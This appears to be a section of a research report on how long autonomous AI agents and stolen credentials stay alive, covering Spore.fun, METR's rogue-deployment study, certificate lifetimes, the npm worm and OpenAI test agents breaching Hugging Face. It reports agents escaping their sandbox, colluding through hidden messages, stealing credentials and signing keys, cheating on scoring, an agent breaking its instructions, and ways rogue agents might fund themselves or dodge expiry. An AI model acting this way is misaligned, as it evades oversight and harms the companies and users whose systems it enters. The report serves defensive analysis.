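By 18 May 2025, less than five months after the launch, all 13 descendants were gone and only the original agent was still running. Under the earlier rule for populations, a line is certain to die out if its agents average no more than one copy each in their lifetimes. Spore.fun's agents averaged well over one copy each for two generations, then fewer than one.

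The rule assumed that agents live and die independently, but Spore.fun's agents all relied on people buying meme coins. The first two offspring, Adam and Eve, attracted large sums almost immediately because the market was active. Hu and Rong also refer to a later "meme-coin winter", when reaching $500,000 would have been much harder for a new agent, whatever its settings.

Traders known as snipers made things worse by watching for new coins and buying the first supply before ordinary buyers could, which left the new agent without the money it needed. Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1". They probably mean the original agent's first attempts to create offspring, since the original agent itself survived. The developers, not the agents, responded by changing the launch process twice, which let later generations start.

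Adam and Eve had identical code but took different positions on human help after a short time on social media. Adam rejected features that would let people influence its offspring, and Eve welcomed them. The project's founder then planned to give Adam's descendants no protection against snipers and Eve's more human involvement. Neither family had a surviving member by 18 May, and Hu and Rong don't report which lasted longer.

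They also don't list a cause of death for each agent. Some of the deaths may be poor evidence of how long the agents could have lasted, because the rules required an unsuccessful agent to destroy itself. An agent could extend its deadline only by succeeding in the market. Without that rule, an agent with a little money left might have kept going for months.

The original agent's wallet was worth about $114,000 on 18 May, which would last almost 21 years at OpenLife's rate of $15 a day. Running out of money was probably not the main threat to the agent on that date, although Spore.fun's actual costs may have been much higher and the value of a cryptocurrency wallet can collapse in a day.

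### What a permanent key leaves out

Spore.fun's agents kept their wallet keys in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner can't read. These keys don't expire and no company can revoke them, but the agents depended on other people for almost everything else.

| Need | Who supplied it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and model calls | Phala's machines | Unpaid rent or loss of the service |
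| A market for the coin | The trading platforms Pump.fun and Raydium | Refusal to trade it, or a lack of buyers |
| An audience | X | Suspension or new API terms |
| A network name | A domain registrar | Non-payment or cancellation |
| Repairs | The developers | Loss of interest |
| Permission to continue | The developers | A kill switch |

The agents also all used the same language model. If that model had become unavailable, every agent would have had to switch at once.

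X was probably the most fragile of these, because the agents relied on it to attract buyers. It limited each account to 2,400 posts a day, but the original agent averaged only about 140. The phone number requirement was a bigger problem. Accounts using X's developer API had to keep a verified number on record, and although the agents generated their own login details, a person probably had to supply the number. In April 2025, X introduced a policy that let it suspend accounts it considered inauthentic. As with the Twitter bots, X could stop an agent from posting without finding the machine it ran on. The agent would still have its wallet, but the coin might lose much of its value.

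The developers could also terminate any agent at will. Hu and Rong conclude that an agent's independence is provisional as long as it depends on platforms and people in these ways. In principle, an agent could reduce its dependence on any one supplier by moving between many small ones that accept cryptocurrency, but Spore.fun did not test how well that works.

### Frozen agents and dead owners

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes a more durable kind of agent, which runs on a blockchain and never dies. When it goes bankrupt, it stays frozen until somebody sends it money, perhaps decades later. The paper is speculative design, which uses invented objects to explore possible futures, so it is not evidence that any agent has come back this way. It cites Spore.fun as a real example of agents that cover their own costs, but Spore.fun's rules required an agent that failed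 to destroy itself.

The idea is more convincing for a wallet than for an agent. A blockchain keeps the wallet and any contracts on it for as long as the network runs. Hu and Fangting point out that stopping a single contract, The DAO, took a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network in 2016. But the language model that makes an agent's decisions runs on an ordinary computer. If a stranger topped up a frozen agent after ten years, its wallet would work again, but its model would probably have been gone for most of that time, and the interfaces it used might have changed too. The PlugX worm on an infected flash drive is easier to revive because it needs only a computer that will run it.

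Hu and Fangting make a stronger case about owners. When the owner of such an agent dies or loses the keys, nothing on the blockchain changes and the agent keeps running. It becomes orphaned, much like a company agent on a service account whose creator has resigned, except that the company can still disable the account once somebody notices the agent.

Hu and Fangting propose a remedy in the form of a fictional Ethereum standard dated 20 February 2035. It requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. If the owner dies and no heir claims the agent, a vote chooses a new owner, and if the vote fails, the agent passes into common ownership. They then look for ways to defeat the rule, ending with an agent that invents a human owner, passes the checks and in effect inherits itself. Each fix they consider is a stronger identity check, so the rule still depends on how reliable that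 check is.

### Tests of the separate skills

Agents in OpenLife and Spore.fun have to meet many needs at once, so it is hard to tell why one failed. RepliBench, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), avoids this problem by separately testing the skills an agent would need to replicate, including obtaining computing power and money. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of the institute's tests on leading models and, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, shows "fast increases in self-replication capabilities".

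Better scores on separate skills don't translate directly into longer survival. If an agent needs to complete 20 steps in a row to keep running and has a 95% chance of completing each one, it completes all 20 only about 36% of the time. It may then have to repeat some of them when a key or a payment method expires. But an agent that can safely retry a failed step will do better than 36%.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a study of a situation closer to a real escape. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do, examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 could set up a rogue deployment, meaning that they run on the company's computers without permission. It concluded that agents at all four companies could start a small one.

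Keeping a rogue agent going was much harder. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. He estimated that the company would need a few days, or at most weeks, to catch a model that tried to do anything significant. This is the closest to a direct estimate of how long a rogue agent would last, although it is one person's judgement about one company at one time. It also depends on people looking for the agent. An orphaned agent that does nothing suspicious could last far longer on the same computers.

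An agent running secretly on a company's computers doesn't need to earn money, because the company already pays for the computing. It must keep its credentials working and maintain backup copies without drawing attention, and one bad mistake can expose it. METR found that the agents made obvious mistakes. When it tested the best models at Anthropic, they did little better than chance at telling good plans for undermining the company's monitoring from bad ones.

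Vermes reports in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* that METR concluded agents at the time could not have made a rogue deployment robust to "a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down". METR also expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its findings are a poor guide to newer models.

In one case in the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use GPT-3.5 through a particular account, but the account had run out of credit. Most orphaned agents would have stopped there. This agent acknowledged the instruction, noted that only its output would be scored, and found a free model online to use instead. This was a single task and the agent broke its instructions to complete it, but it suggests that an empty account may not stop a capable agent if a free service can do the same job.

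### Whether a rogue agent could pay its way

In 2024, METR argued that rogue agents could fund themselves and would be hard to shut down. *Self-Sovereign Agent* makes a similar case and divides the path to independence into four levels. At the first, a person supplies the agent's money and accounts. At the second, the agent pays its own costs but still depends on one host or account. At the third, it can copy itself to new hosts faster than others remove the copies. At the fourth, it can also adapt its methods when conditions change.

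OpenLife's agents were at the first level. The original Spore.fun agent came closest to the second, since it had plenty of money but ran on Phala's machines and its developers could switch it off. It and its descendants tried to reach the third level and failed. *Self-Sovereign Agent* presents that level as a race between copying and takedowns, but Spore.fun's descendants apparently stopped running without any provider trying to take them down. Copying also has to keep up with the loss of agents that run out of money or fail for other reasons, which makes the race harder to win.

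The evidence that agents can fund themselves is mixed. Besides the Spore.fun agent's wallet, Hu and Rong describe a chatbot called Terminal of Truths that obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Both agents benefited from excitement about AI and cryptocurrency, and the Spore.fun agent's 13 descendants couldn't repeat its success. OpenLife's first sale brought in $5 after twelve weeks. 80,000 Hours reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of the four runs. However, four days is a short time to start a business, and sami took 85 days to make its first sale.

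The results are similar for ordinary online work. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a benchmark of freelance projects in which an agent completed only 2.5% to a professional standard, though that result is from 2025 and newer agents may do better. It also mentions an agent that reportedly wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Some models cost about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week, so an agent with that income would have about $32 left for everything else. It would be close to breaking even if the income continued and the website didn't ban it.

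A rogue agent may not need a steady income at first. If it got $5,000 and spent $15 a day, it could last about eleven months without earning anything. *Self-Sovereign Agent* also warns that an agent looking for the highest return may find that illegal work pays better. The failures in OpenLife and in the four runs with Claude Opus 4.7 are therefore stronger evidence that honest agents can't support themselves than that agents willing to steal can't.

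None of these cases properly tests the claim that rogue agents would be hard to shut down. The claim is mainly about agents spread across many providers, with separate money and accounts. OpenLife's researchers could stop any agent, Spore.fun had a kill switch, and METR's 2026 study covered agents inside a single company's systems.

The two parts of METR's argument are also in some tension. The agents that raised the most money did so by becoming well known, and a rogue agent that posts on X every few minutes to promote its coin is easy to find. An agent that hides would have to rely on theft, fraud or anonymous work. Theft and fraud give victims and banks a reason to look for it, and anonymous work often requires an account that a real person has verified.

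## Shorter lifetimes for web certificates

The companies that issue and check web certificates are deliberately shortening how long they last, whereas the authentication failures that cut off OpenLife's agents were accidental. From March 2029, a new certificate will last at most 47 days, down from 398 at the start of 2026. This is probably the largest deliberate cut in credential lifetimes so far, because it applies to almost every public website. It will hardly affect software that renews its own certificates, but unattended sites without automatic renewal will fail sooner.

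### What a certificate proves

When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a file that links its domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. A basic certificate proves only that the applicant controls the name, not that a person runs the site or that the site is honest.

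As with a network name, an agent needs its own certificate only if other machines connect to it, for example because it sells something on its own website.

Many sites renew their certificates automatically through a standard called ACME. A program on the server requests a new certificate from a certificate authority, which replies with a random value. The program publishes that value on the site or in the domain's public records. The authority checks for the value to confirm that the program controls the domain, then signs a new certificate, which the program installs. The exchange takes seconds, without human involvement. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, issues certificates this way for free.

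### The schedule and the reasons for it

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the limits on certificate lifetimes. In April 2025 its members voted on a proposal from Clint Wilson of Apple. According to the forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 authorities and all four voting browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported it, five authorities abstained and nobody voted against.

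The table lists the limits reproduced in PKI Solutions' *CA/Browser Forum Certificate Validity Updates 2025* (2025). The last two columns show how often a site must renew its certificate if it waits until the last day, and how often if it follows Let's Encrypt's advice to renew after two thirds of the lifetime.

| Date of issue | Longest lifetime | Renewals a year, on the last day | Renewals a year, at two thirds |
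|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 | 11.6 |

The Forum's main argument is that a certificate records what was true on the day it was issued. If the domain later changes hands or somebody steals the key, the old certificate still works. The authority can revoke it, but according to the ballot, authorities don't revoke every bad certificate on time, and browsers can't always find out quickly when they do. An expiry date works without revocation because the browser can check it against its own clock.

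Revocation can be fast when few certificates are involved and the danger is obvious. In October 2026 someone proved they held the private keys to eight certificates that the certificate authority eMudhra used to sign other certificates. Root.cz's *Certifikační autoritě eMudhra unikly klíče, prohlížeče urychleně revokují* reports that Firefox and Chrome blocked all eight on 17 October, the day Mozilla heard of the leak. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. This does little to weaken the Forum's argument, because blocking eight certificates is much easier than keeping every browser up to date on all the ordinary certificates that need revoking.

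The schedule will also cut how long an authority may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls a domain, from 398 days to 10. In *Discussion Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025), the email thread about the proposal, Aaron Gable pointed out that this period adds to the certificate's lifetime. Someone who controlled a domain for an hour could request a certificate on the last day that the check counted, then use it until it expired. This gave them up to 796 days after the check under the old limits, and will give them up to 57 from 2029. The same limit would apply to a rogue agent that briefly took over somebody's domain.

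### The objections

Dimitris Zacharopoulos of HARICA, a Greek certificate authority, made the most detailed case against 47 days in the same thread. He compared certificates to passports, which last five or ten years although people sometimes change their names. He argued that how often to check should depend on how often domains change hands, and asked whether anybody had figures. He supported a limit of 100 days, reached by 2030, because 90-day certificates had worked well for years. Going to 47 days would mean issuing about eight times as many certificates as before. Some of HARICA's customers in research, education and government also ran old systems that could not renew certificates automatically, and might have to hire people to do it.

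Gable replied that many automated programs already check several times a day whether a renewal is due, so a shorter lifetime requires no change to them. Zacharopoulos agreed about automated sites, but the two disagreed about the others. Their main disagreement was whether the owners of those sites needed five years to automate or would do it in three if they had to, and neither had data that could settle it.

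Wendy Brown, another participant, pointed out that many organisations forbid changes to their systems for certain periods, often around the end of the year. An owner can usually schedule the renewal of a 90-day certificate around such a freeze, but a 47-day certificate leaves much less room.

In *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025), the Taiwanese authority TWCA gave a different reason for abstaining. It expected that some sites that failed to automate would give up encryption, because browsers show a small warning for an unencrypted site and a full-page warning for an expired certificate. Visitors to those sites would be worse off than with a long-lived certificate. HARICA voted for the final version, which still ended at 47 days.

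### What happened in 2026

Nobody seems to have measured how the first cut affected outages or workloads, and it is still early to do so. Sectigo's *Keeping an eye on the TLS clock* says the first certificates under the new limit would expire on 30 September 2026. DigiCert's *Industry says goodbye to 397-day maximum validity public TLS and QWAC certificates* reports that the company switched to 199 days on 24 February, so some expired slightly earlier. A 398-day certificate issued just before the new limit took effect lasts until mid-April 2027, so the owner of a neglected site may not have noticed the change yet.

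The most relevant survey was done too early to measure the effect of the new limit. It was commissioned by Sectigo, which sells certificates, and covered 500 senior IT and security staff in July 2026. Help Net Security's *IT bosses are confident they've found the certificates they don't know about* (2026) reports that 61% said their organisation had suffered a certificate-related outage or incident in the previous 12 months. Most of those months fell under the old limit, and no certificate had yet reached an expiry date set by the new one, so the figure is better read as a baseline for later surveys.

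About 61% of the survey's respondents automated half or fewer of their certificate renewals, and only 4% automated more than 90%. Yet 40% called themselves very prepared for monthly renewals, saying they already had automation in place. At most 35% automated more than half, so some of that 40% were probably wrong about their own systems.

A Microsoft outage on 31 August 2026 stopped some customers from connecting Outlook to their email. Error messages suggested that the company had let a certificate expire, according to Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026). The new limit is unlikely to have caused this. A certificate issued for the full 200 days on 15 March, when the limit took effect, would have lasted until October, so one that expired in August was either issued before the limit or issued for less than 200 days.

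*Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by DigiCert, which sells certificates. A typical failure may cost much less than the amount in the title.

### Eight renewals a year by hand and by machine

Suppose a company has 100 certificates, each renewal takes an hour by hand, and staff forget one renewal in fifty. With 398-day certificates, they spend about 92 hours a year on renewals and let roughly two certificates lapse. With 47-day certificates, they spend about 780 hours and let about sixteen lapse. These rates are made up, but the ratio between the two cases depends only on the lifetimes. Renewing the 47-day certificates after two thirds of their lifetime leaves time to catch mistakes but raises the work to nearly 1,200 hours a year.

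A program does the same renewals in minutes of computing time, so the University of Texas' *(DC) Certificate Lifespans Shrinking* tells staff that no one should replace certificates by hand.

The difference is just as large when the person responsible leaves. If an administrator renews a certificate by hand on its last day and leaves at a random point in the cycle, the certificate lasts another 199 days on average under the old limit and about 24 under the final one. If a program handles renewal, an agent on the server keeps its certificate after the administrator leaves for as long as the program works, just as it would keep automatically renewed tokens.

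Shorter certificate lifetimes could even increase the number of abandoned systems that last for years. A site renewed by hand used to fail within 398 days of being forgotten. If the new schedule persuades its owner to automate renewal before abandoning it, the site may survive for much longer. Browser makers are also pushing for automation. Ristić (2026) reports in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* that Google has made ACME central to its draft rules for the next generation of certificates in Chrome.

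Automated renewal also needs occasional maintenance. Let's Encrypt will cut its default certificate lifetime from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027, and to 45 in 2028. Most automated sites should need no changes, but Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt TLS certificate lifetimes to drop from 90 to 64 days* (2026) repeats Let's Encrypt's advice to search old scripts for fixed numbers such as 80. A script that renews every 80 days would leave its site without a valid certificate for 16 days in each cycle. An orphaned agent that depends on that script would work only intermittently, though nobody had decided to stop it.

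Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last 160 hours, a little over six days. It issued the first one in February 2025 and opened them to everyone in January 2026 (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). They are optional, and Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* reports that there is no plan to make them the default. Renewing at two thirds of the lifetime means about 82 renewals a year, too many to reasonably do by hand.

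With these certificates, the site goes down about 53 hours after the renewal program breaks, compared with 30 days for a 90-day certificate. Very short lifetimes therefore limit an orphaned agent whose renewal program fails.

### The domain name and the issuer

An agent that renews its certificates automatically must keep paying for its domain name, because it has to prove control of that name at every renewal. How long it lasts therefore depends on whether it keeps paying the registrar, rather than on how long each certificate is valid.

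Let's Encrypt now also issues certificates for IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. An agent that uses one doesn't need a domain name, but it must keep paying for the machine or connection that has the address.

A certificate authority can also refuse to serve a customer. Since July 2026, foreign certificate authorities have revoked 10,974 certificates belonging to about 1,300 Russian companies, according to *Российские сайты под угрозой* (2026). GlobalSign revoked 4,830 of them and HARICA 3,456. The reasons included sanctions and complaints from third parties. Automatic renewal doesn't help a site whose authority has cut it off, though the site can apply to another one. An authority could also cut off a rogue agent once somebody had reported its domain.

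### The Chromecasts that stopped in March 2025

An expired certificate can stop unattended machines that have no way to renew it. Google's second-generation Chromecast, released in 2015, plays video from a phone on a television, and its sister product, Chromecast Audio, does the same for sound. Both relied on an intermediate certificate, which is used to verify the certificates below it. According to Cyber Security News, this one was valid from 12 March 2015 to 9 March 2025. Thomson reported in The Register that it expired at 16:44 UTC that day, and that owners then saw an "untrusted device" error when they tried to play anything.

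Google's own authority had issued the certificate, so owners could not renew it or get a replacement elsewhere. Many tried a factory reset, the usual remedy, but then could not set the device up again. Google (2025) posted updates on its support forum. It began sending out new firmware on 13 March and declared the fault fixed on 17 March, eight days after the expiry. Owners who had reset their devices also needed a new version of the Google Home app, which reached everyone on 20 March.

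The Forum's limits don't cover this kind of private certificate, and its long life was part of the problem. A company that renews a certificate every month quickly finds out if the process is broken, but nobody had needed to replace this one for ten years. In *Addressing the Chromecast Certificate Expiration*, written for DigiCert, McAllister (2025) says that many makers of household devices still issue a certificate once and never replace it, so similar failures are likely.

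For anyone who wants to limit the life of AI agents, the Chromecast failure is the clearest example of an expiry date that took effect on every machine at once. The devices had power, an internet connection and working hardware, and their owners wanted to keep using them, but they stayed broken until Google acted. An agent would be in the same position if it depended on a certificate that only its developer could renew and that other people's machines checked. If the agent's own machine checked the date, a rogue agent could try setting the clock back. One forum user gave Chromecast owners similar advice, to change their device's date to 1 March.

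However, the expiry stopped only legitimate devices, and they recovered because Google still had engineers to write new firmware and a working way to deliver it. If Google had gone out of business, the expiry would probably have disabled every device permanently.

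## Credentials stolen faster than they expire: the npm worm and the Hugging Face breach

One expired certificate stopped every second-generation Chromecast because the devices had no way to get another. A program that steals credentials can keep running after it loses one, if it finds another in time. Two recent cases give some evidence on whether short credential lifetimes stop such a program. In 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud used stolen publishing tokens to spread through the npm software registry. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform, and collected credentials as they went.

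### A worm that spread with publishing tokens

npm is a registry of packages, which are ready-made pieces of JavaScript code that programmers build into their own software. GitHub runs the registry, and publishers release more than 30,000 packages on it every day. Publishing requires a credential. Many developers kept a long-lived token for this purpose on their own computer or in an automated build system.

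Shai-Hulud needed those tokens to spread. When someone installed an infected package, the worm searched for credentials and used any npm token it found to publish infected versions of that person's packages. It also stole other kinds of secrets, so limits on npm tokens could prevent only part of the damage.

Unlike PlugX, which could spread without anyone's permission, Shai-Hulud needed npm to accept each upload, so GitHub had a central place to stop it. eSecurity Planet's *Wormable Malware Triggers GitHub’s Push for Stronger npm Security* reports that after the first wave, in September 2025, GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads that matched the worm. But removing a package doesn't cancel the credentials the worm has already stolen.

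### GitHub's new limits

GitHub announced a plan that month to shorten the life of publishing tokens. The Hacker News (2025) described a limit of seven days, but the rule that took effect in October was looser. According to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025), tokens last seven days by default and 90 at most, because a stolen token does less damage if it works for less time.

| Credential | Before | After |
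|---|---|---|
| New tokens that can publish | 30 days by default, no maximum | 7 days by default, 90 at most |
| Existing tokens of the same type | Whatever the owner had chosen | Ended by 3 February 2026 at the latest |
| Classic tokens, an older type | Long-lived | Revoked on 9 December 2025 |
| Signing in from the command line | A long-lived token | A session that lasts two hours |

Mistral's cap on API keys didn't apply to existing keys, but GitHub applied its limit to existing tokens. Under GitHub's *npm security update* (2025), published on 5 November, tokens due to expire after 3 February would expire on that date instead, 90 days after the announcement. The update also set 19 November as the last day for classic tokens, but GitHub revoked them all 20 days after that date (*npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025).

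GitHub also encouraged trusted publishing, which removes the need for a stored token. A build system proves to npm which job it is running and receives a credential for that job alone. A worm that searches a developer's laptop then finds no npm token to steal. A worm running inside the publishing job might still misuse the credential during the job. GitHub reported in 2026 that recent malware had targeted weaknesses in build systems as well as package registries.

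It is hard to tell whether the later waves were smaller. In the same post, GitHub described a year of attacks that had spread malware to "hundreds of open source projects". That figure covers several attacks, and one project can publish many packages, so it can't be compared with the 500 packages of September 2025. GitHub also finds malicious code in hundreds of new packages every day, though much of it may be unrelated to Shai-Hulud. A person checks each detection before GitHub acts, because wrongly blocking even 1% of uploads would disrupt hundreds of legitimate publishers a day. This check gives a fast worm some time to spread, whatever the token limits are.

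### What the limits cost publishers

Package maintainers supported the aims of GitHub's new npm security plan but worried about automated workflows, support for large companies and the work of managing tokens (Gooding, 2025, *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub’s New npm Security Plan*).

Some of these problems soon appeared. ApostropheCMS, which publishes many packages, warned in its *npm cheat sheet* that readers would have to sign in again every two hours. CircleCI runs automated builds for other companies, and some of those builds had started to fail. Its *npm is seeing error code E401 / 401 unauthorized from NPM registry* told affected customers to create new tokens and keep track of the expiry dates themselves. Trusted publishing was the alternative, but CircleCI was still working with GitHub to become an approved provider, so its customers could not all switch at once.

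A company with 50 publishing tokens now has to make at least 203 replacements a year, because each token lasts at most 90 days. With the default lifetime of seven days, it would have to make about 2,600. The extra work may be why GitHub moved away from a strict seven-day limit.

The December revocation cut off orphaned programs, just as the end of free access to Twitter's API had. An unattended job that published with a classic token could no longer do so after 9 December 2025. If somebody gave it a new token and then left, it would lose access again within 90 days, but switching it to trusted publishing could let it keep publishing for years.

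### How quickly an intruder must find replacements

Suppose that each credential an intruder holds lets it obtain β new working credentials a day, and that each one lasts T days. Each credential then yields βT replacements, on average, before it expires. If βT is below 1, the intruder loses credentials faster than it replaces them and tends to run out. This is the same condition given earlier for a line of copied agents.

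The condition fits a worm because each stolen token can put infected code on more machines. A single intruder might instead find credentials at a steady rate of β a day, no matter how many it already holds. There is then no sharp threshold, and the intruder runs out of working credentials only if it goes T days without finding a new one.

The expected time before this happens is easy to work out. After each find, the wait until either the next find or the expiry of the newest credential averages (1 − e^(−βT))/β days. Expiry comes first with probability e^(−βT), so the intruder goes through e^(βT) of these waits on average, including the last. Multiplying the two gives

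(e^(βT) − 1)/β days.

The table uses β = 0.5, or one new credential every two days. This rate is only an illustration.

| Lifetime of a credential | βT | Expected access at a steady rate of finds |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 | No practical limit |
| 7 days | 3.5 | 64 days |
| 2 days | 1 | 3.4 days |
| 1 day | 0.5 | 1.3 days |
| 1 hour | 0.02 | About 1 hour |

At this rate, cutting the token lifetime from 90 days to seven would not stop a worm, because each token would still lead to 3.5 others. The lifetime would have to fall below two days to stop it.

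The weakest assumption is that β stays constant. A worm probably spreads most soon after it steals a token. If it finds three new tokens on the first day and none after that, it gets three replacements whether the stolen token lasts one day or 90. GitHub's cap would then do little to slow the worm, though it would still limit what the thieves could do with leftover tokens weeks later. β can instead rise quickly when an intruder moves deeper into a company's network, because internal systems hold many credentials in one place.

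β also depends on T. Suppose that people accidentally publish tokens at a constant rate. If each token lasts half as long, half as many of the published ones work at any moment, so an intruder searching public pages finds working tokens half as often. Halving T then also halves β, and βT falls to a quarter. Shorter lifetimes do much less against an intruder on a machine that renews its tokens automatically, because there is always a current token to take.

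The calculation also assumes that every stolen credential is new, that all credentials are interchangeable, and that nobody revokes one early. A token stolen at a random point in its life has on average only half its time left, which favours the defender. Different credentials also open different systems, so an intruder that loses the one it needs may be stuck even if it has plenty of others.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

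The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access, and it had turned off some of the safeguards its customers' agents have. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

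Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the incident for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Redwood Research puts the number of agents at roughly 1,200. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and used it to share credentials.

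The accounts differ somewhat on the motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the independent investigation, writes that the agents had a way to cheat on every task within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. In both accounts, the agents were trying to do well on a test, not to keep themselves running, but they were still rogue agents in the sense used here.

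The dates below come mainly from the technical report by OpenAI and are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents gained | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Administrator credentials for an internal OpenAI service that supplies software packages | |
| 27 June | | OpenAI staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 5 July | | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
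| 8 July | Internet access again | |
| 9 July | A leaked login for an account at an outside storage company | |
| 10 July | 14 working Hugging Face user tokens from a public dataset | |
| 11 July | Hugging Face's internal credentials for cloud services, source code, messaging and its private network | |
| 12 July | Database credentials and dozens of API keys for outside services | |
| 13 July | Copies of private source code | Hugging Face cut off the intruders' network access |
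| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the breach and said it had revoked the affected credentials |
| 19 July | Administrator access at OpenAI again, and 956 stored secrets | OpenAI began to stop the tests |

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* places about 44% of them on 11 July, the day the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Less than 13 hours after first running commands there, the agents had administrator access to several groups of machines.

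Despite that access, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to hold test problems and solutions. Hugging Face found no changes to the public models or software that people download.

### Two days after a revocation

OpenAI's response on 5 July is a useful test of revocation because the agents still had the same task at the time. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI revoked the credentials, fixed the flaw the agents had used and deleted their messages, and believed it had solved the problem.

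OpenAI brought a rebuilt version of the service online at 01:16 on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, the agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in the same service. The tests were not running for part of that time. Nothing suggests the agents regained access with the old credentials, so the revocation appears to have worked.

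Losing their credentials delayed these agents by about two days, whereas an orphaned program would have stopped for good if someone had revoked its only key on 5 July. That delay is roughly the threshold lifetime in the example with β = 0.5, though the comparison is loose because OpenAI removed several kinds of access at once. It still suggests that the 99% repair rate assumed for tokens in the first estimate may be reasonable for a capable agent that is willing to break in, although an ordinary agent should not try to.

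### Which lifetimes would have made a difference

The agents first obtained credentials from inside Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, and their last recorded action came just under 58 hours later. Neither a seven-day nor a 90-day limit on tokens would have been a serious obstacle. A new token with either limit would have outlasted the intrusion. A token at a random point in its life when the intrusion began would have had about a 34% chance of expiring during those 58 hours under a seven-day limit, and less than a 3% chance under a 90-day limit.

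Credentials that expired within hours might have run out faster than the agents could replace them. OpenAI's timeline names at least 22 credentials that the agents gained from 9 to 11 July, including the 14 user tokens, or about seven a day for the whole group. At a constant rate, the group would gain fewer than one new credential per credential lifetime (βT < 1) only if credentials lasted less than about three and a half hours.

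The rate varied widely, however. The agents gained at least two credentials on 9 July, 14 the next day, six on 11 July and dozens on 12 July. On the busiest evening, they found four in about an hour and a half. At that pace, they would have found more than one replacement for each credential before it expired, even if credentials lasted only an hour. That evening was deliberately chosen as a burst of activity. The count includes only the finds that OpenAI considered important, so the true rate could have been higher throughout.

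The agents also quickly used the credentials they found. They discovered the leaked login for the storage company at 18:14 on 9 July and were using it 45 minutes later. They took a key to Hugging Face's private network at 20:18 on 11 July. According to noze, they had used such a key by 21:23, and OpenAI records another use nearly 27 hours after the theft. A one-hour limit on the key would probably have prevented the later use, unless the agents had gone back for a new key.

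SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the breach relied mainly on exposed credentials and recommends short-lived ones. This is good advice for the credentials that the agents found in public places. The 14 user tokens were in a public dataset, and the storage login was in an archive of leaked text. Nobody has said how old they were, but credentials that expired within hours would very likely have been useless by the time an agent found them.

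Short credential lifetimes would have helped less once the agents were inside. Some of the credentials they took there were already temporary, issued to each machine by the cloud platform and replaced automatically. An agent that still controls the machine can take the replacement.

The agents also stole signing keys, which a system uses to mark its tokens as genuine. An agent with a signing key can keep making new tokens as old ones expire, until somebody replaces the key. Limiting tokens to one hour therefore gives much less protection against this kind of theft if the system keeps the same signing key for years.

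Those keys remained useful after the agents that stole them had finished. On 13 July, agents took the signing key of OpenAI's package service. Six days later, agents running on a different unreleased model found the key material in files the earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators. The key had in effect passed from one group of agents to another without any agent copying itself.

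### What ended the break-in

No credential is known to have expired early enough to hinder the attackers. Dubach and noze report that Hugging Face cut the intruders' access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company also closed the weaknesses they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the credentials it knew about.

Finding out which credentials to revoke took a lot of work because the agents had disguised much of the data they took. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets. If Hugging Face had relied on that search, the rest might have kept working. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with hosted AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

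The company also began replacing secrets that it had no particular reason to think the agents had taken, and advised all its users to replace their access tokens. Expiry dates would have invalidated some of these credentials automatically, without anyone needing to know which ones had been stolen. This is a better reason for short lifetimes than the hope of stopping the agents during the attack.

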